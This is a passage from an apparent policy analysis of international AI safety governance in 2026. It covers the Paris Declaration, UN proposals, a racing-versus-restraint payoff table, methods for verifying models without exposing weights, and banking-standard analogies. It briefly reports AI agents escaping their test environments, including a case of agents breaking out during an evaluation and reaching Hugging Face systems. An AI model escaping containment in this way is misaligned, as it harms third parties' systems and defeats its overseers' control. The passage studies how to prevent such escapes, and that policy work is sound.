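China's leaders express more support for international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. The proposal appeals to governments that fear exclusion, but the location would also give China influence over the organisation's agenda. China did not sign two of the more specific agreements, the ministers' statement in Seoul in 2024 and the Paris Declaration of November 2026.

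Britain, France, Germany and Canada, which commentators often call "middle powers", want rules that cover developers in both the United States and China, but the four have not agreed on one text. Canada signed both the Call for Control in September and the Paris Declaration in November. Germany signed only the Call, and Britain and France signed only the declaration.

The Call is the stronger of the two. In it, the leaders ask for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to do their job, Biometric Update reports. British law has no such requirement, which may be one reason Britain didn't sign.

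India objects more to other countries writing the rules than to the rules themselves. At the Paris summit of February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that AI governance also had to give the Global South access to the technology, because computing power, talent and data are scarcest there. That November he asked the G20 for a global compact on AI, with human oversight, safety by design and transparency among its principles. Burnham proposed something similar a year later. Britain would be more likely to win India's support if it presented the Manchester Compact as a continuation of Modi's idea and invited Indian officials to help draft it.

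### The Paris meeting of November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories of the resulting declaration: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. News reports give slightly different numbers, perhaps because the declaration stayed open to new signatories.

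*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States did not sign the Paris Call, although Bessent took part, and that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Macron was exaggerating when he said he had secured commitments "from everyone", as quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

The declaration goes further than the companies' Seoul commitments in some ways. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This matters because the incidents of 2026 happened during tests, before the models reached customers. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

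Other parts of the declaration are weak. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that allows little access now could continue to do so. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this has little effect in a country that has no such standards. The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

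If the public repository contains comparable test results by the Manchester summit, other governments will be able to use them whether or not they signed.

### The United Nations route

The UN has the widest membership. Its General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December to build support for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. The meeting falls on the second day of the G20 summit in Miami, so G20 leaders will be occupied there.

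The most ambitious proposal at the UN comes from Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, who in September proposed a framework convention on AI safeguards. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, as a model for technical standards and to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for verification. He admitted that countries don't trust one another, so he wants to start with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting. The Network and the Paris signatories are already trying to do something close to this.

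By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had backed a declaration that supports Singapore's plan and urges the General Assembly to open negotiations. These are individual legislators, not governments. Even if negotiations begin, states will have to decide whether to accept each other's evaluations and whether an international body can enforce anything.

### Would restraint help a rival?

A government may fear that if it slows its own developers, a rival will catch up or pull ahead. The table shows one government's payoff for each combination of choices, using invented numbers.

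| | The rival restrains its developers | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain our developers | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 4 if the winner takes everything; 2 if racing endangers us too | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 4, a government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If racing alone is worth only 2, because a model that escapes control would also harm the country that built it, restraint is better if the rival restrains its developers too. Let *p* be the probability that the rival does so. Restraint is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* is above 50%.

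Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins", which Frudd quotes, describes the winner-takes-everything case, while Burnham's warnings describe the other one. Research on loss of control can therefore affect whether governments want an agreement at all. Good inspections can raise *p* by making broken promises easier to detect.

The best way to address the fear of losing the AI race is to start with promises that don't affect who wins. A government gives away little by warning others about an escaped AI agent, and neither the United States nor China wants criminals to have AI that can break into power stations. Bessent follows the same logic when he separates weapons from competition.

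This reply does not work for a slowdown. On 16 November the US Department of Commerce moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in foreign data centres. Washington might feel safer slowing down if such controls protected its lead, but Beijing could see a slowdown on those terms as a plan to keep it behind.

### Can states check each other without giving away secrets?

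An inspector needs to know what a model can do, but the developer doesn't want anyone to copy the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The inspector also needs to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass.

Testing a model on the developer's own computers can protect its weights, because the inspector supplies the tasks and sees the model's actions but never receives the weights. The developer could still present a safer model than the one it uses. To make this harder, the developer can give the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspector can then compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use, though someone must also check that the computer is fingerprinting the right file.

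Researchers have suggested a similar check on training. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and records their fingerprints. Inspectors later pick some intervals at random, repeat the training for those intervals and see whether they get the same results. If the developer falsified 5% of the intervals, 60 random checks would catch at least one false interval about 95% of the time, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. Repeating the training on different hardware can give slightly different results, so inspectors need to agree on how much difference to allow.

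None of this reveals an undeclared data centre. Very large ones use so much electricity that satellites and power records may reveal them, but a government could spread the work over several smaller sites. It could also use a permitted data centre for forbidden work at night.

Publicly funded research is much better at testing a model than at finding a hidden one. AISI can test the cyber skills of any model it can obtain, and the Network's exercises have shown how to find out why two institutes get different scores, which would help in a dispute between states. But judging by their stated subjects, none of Britain's four main grant programmes for AI safety is mainly about checking whether other states comply. Safeguarded AI comes closest, but a mathematical proof about one system can't show that a government has no other systems.

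The Trump–Xi promise on weapons is even harder to verify. A programmer could remove the step in which a human approves an attack, and foreign inspectors could not see the change. Even if the step remains, the human could approve everything the machine suggests. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders might come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war unless there are clear rules about which decisions people must make.

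The best response to the secrecy problem is for states to verify in stages. They could start with declared models and cyber skills, where the tests are best and inspectors need to see the least. This would leave secret programmes unchecked, but it would give both sides practice in handling each other's evidence.

### Who is able to take part?

Most governments can't test a frontier model themselves, and even Britain depends on decisions made in Washington. On 11 October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American developers giving Britain's AISI early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The block may explain why Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from AISI in September.

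Customers can also lose access. In June the US blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and because the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports. Governments without their own AI developers have good reason to want a say in such decisions.

Britain can best respond by sharing what it has, as Burnham has offered to do. The Paris repository could also give other governments tests and results they would struggle to produce themselves.

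Developing countries also take part in technical work. At a June 2026 meeting of the ITU group that writes security standards, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries that borrow from the World Bank. But attending a standards meeting doesn't give a country the staff or computers to check a developer's claims. A government that receives AISI's results still has to trust AISI, so shared laboratories or joint test teams would be better than access to British reports.

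### The scientists' letter and Chatham House

On 13 October 2026, some 420 scientists from more than 30 countries published an open letter calling for an international body to set common standards for AI, according to CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among them. CNA reports that the body would set standards for containing advanced models with cyber skills and keep a register of serious security incidents that it would eventually make public. The scientists want developers to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also want developers to adopt strict containment standards now, while governments work on formal oversight.

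The letter followed several incidents in which models escaped their test environments. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke out during an evaluation in July and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The scientists' remedy suits the problem because an agent with no outside connection can't attack other people's systems over the internet. AISI has already run its Zero Energy tests this way, though this made them somewhat less realistic.

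Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect bad engineering, not an existential threat. Even if he is right, stricter containment is a sensible response. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, considers the AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue systems. This is a better objection to a new body than LeCun's, but European law has limited reach over a model that an American company is still testing in the United States.

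Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of the United States and China.

The scientists give more specific recommendations for developers, but Chatham House is more realistic about who can enforce them. Companies can adopt containment standards now, without waiting for Trump and Xi. But an international body that excluded the United States and China would have no authority over most frontier developers, except through the markets where they sell. A coalition of willing countries could require containment from any developer that sells to its governments. This would put pressure on American companies, but much less on a Chinese developer that sells mainly at home.

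### What banking rules can teach

Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope for now of a binding US–China treaty on the pace of AI development. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which the Greek site Zougla published as *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), he proposes an international standards body modelled on those that govern global finance.

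The obvious example is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central banks from a group of rich countries set up in 1974 after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted payments abroad. In January 1987 Britain and the United States published a joint proposal on how much capital banks should hold to absorb losses. Japan then joined them, and in 1988 the whole committee agreed on a minimum of 8% of a bank's risk-adjusted assets. Because the committee can't make law, each country put the rule into effect itself. Supervisors could also make it harder for a foreign bank that didn't meet the minimum to operate in their countries.

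The Basel Committee's model for setting banking standards fits AI in several ways. Two governments with the leading firms could agree on a rule and bring others in later. Technical staff could do most of the work. The United States and China, both members of the Basel Committee, could accept a standard without signing a treaty. AISI and its American counterpart have tested models together before, so they could draft the first version of a standard.

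The comparison fails partly because nobody can measure a model's danger the way a supervisor can calculate a bank's capital from audited accounts. Bank supervisors can also demand documents and punish banks, powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Later Basel rules let large banks use their own models to estimate risk, and many banks had too little capital in the 2008 crisis. Frontier developers now set their own risk thresholds, so they could underestimate their risks in the same way.

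Pressure from other members has limits too. In 2014 the committee's reviewers found the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" with the agreed standard, but the EU faced no penalty.

The Basel Committee took 14 years to agree on its first capital rule, whereas AISI's cyber tests can be out of date within months.
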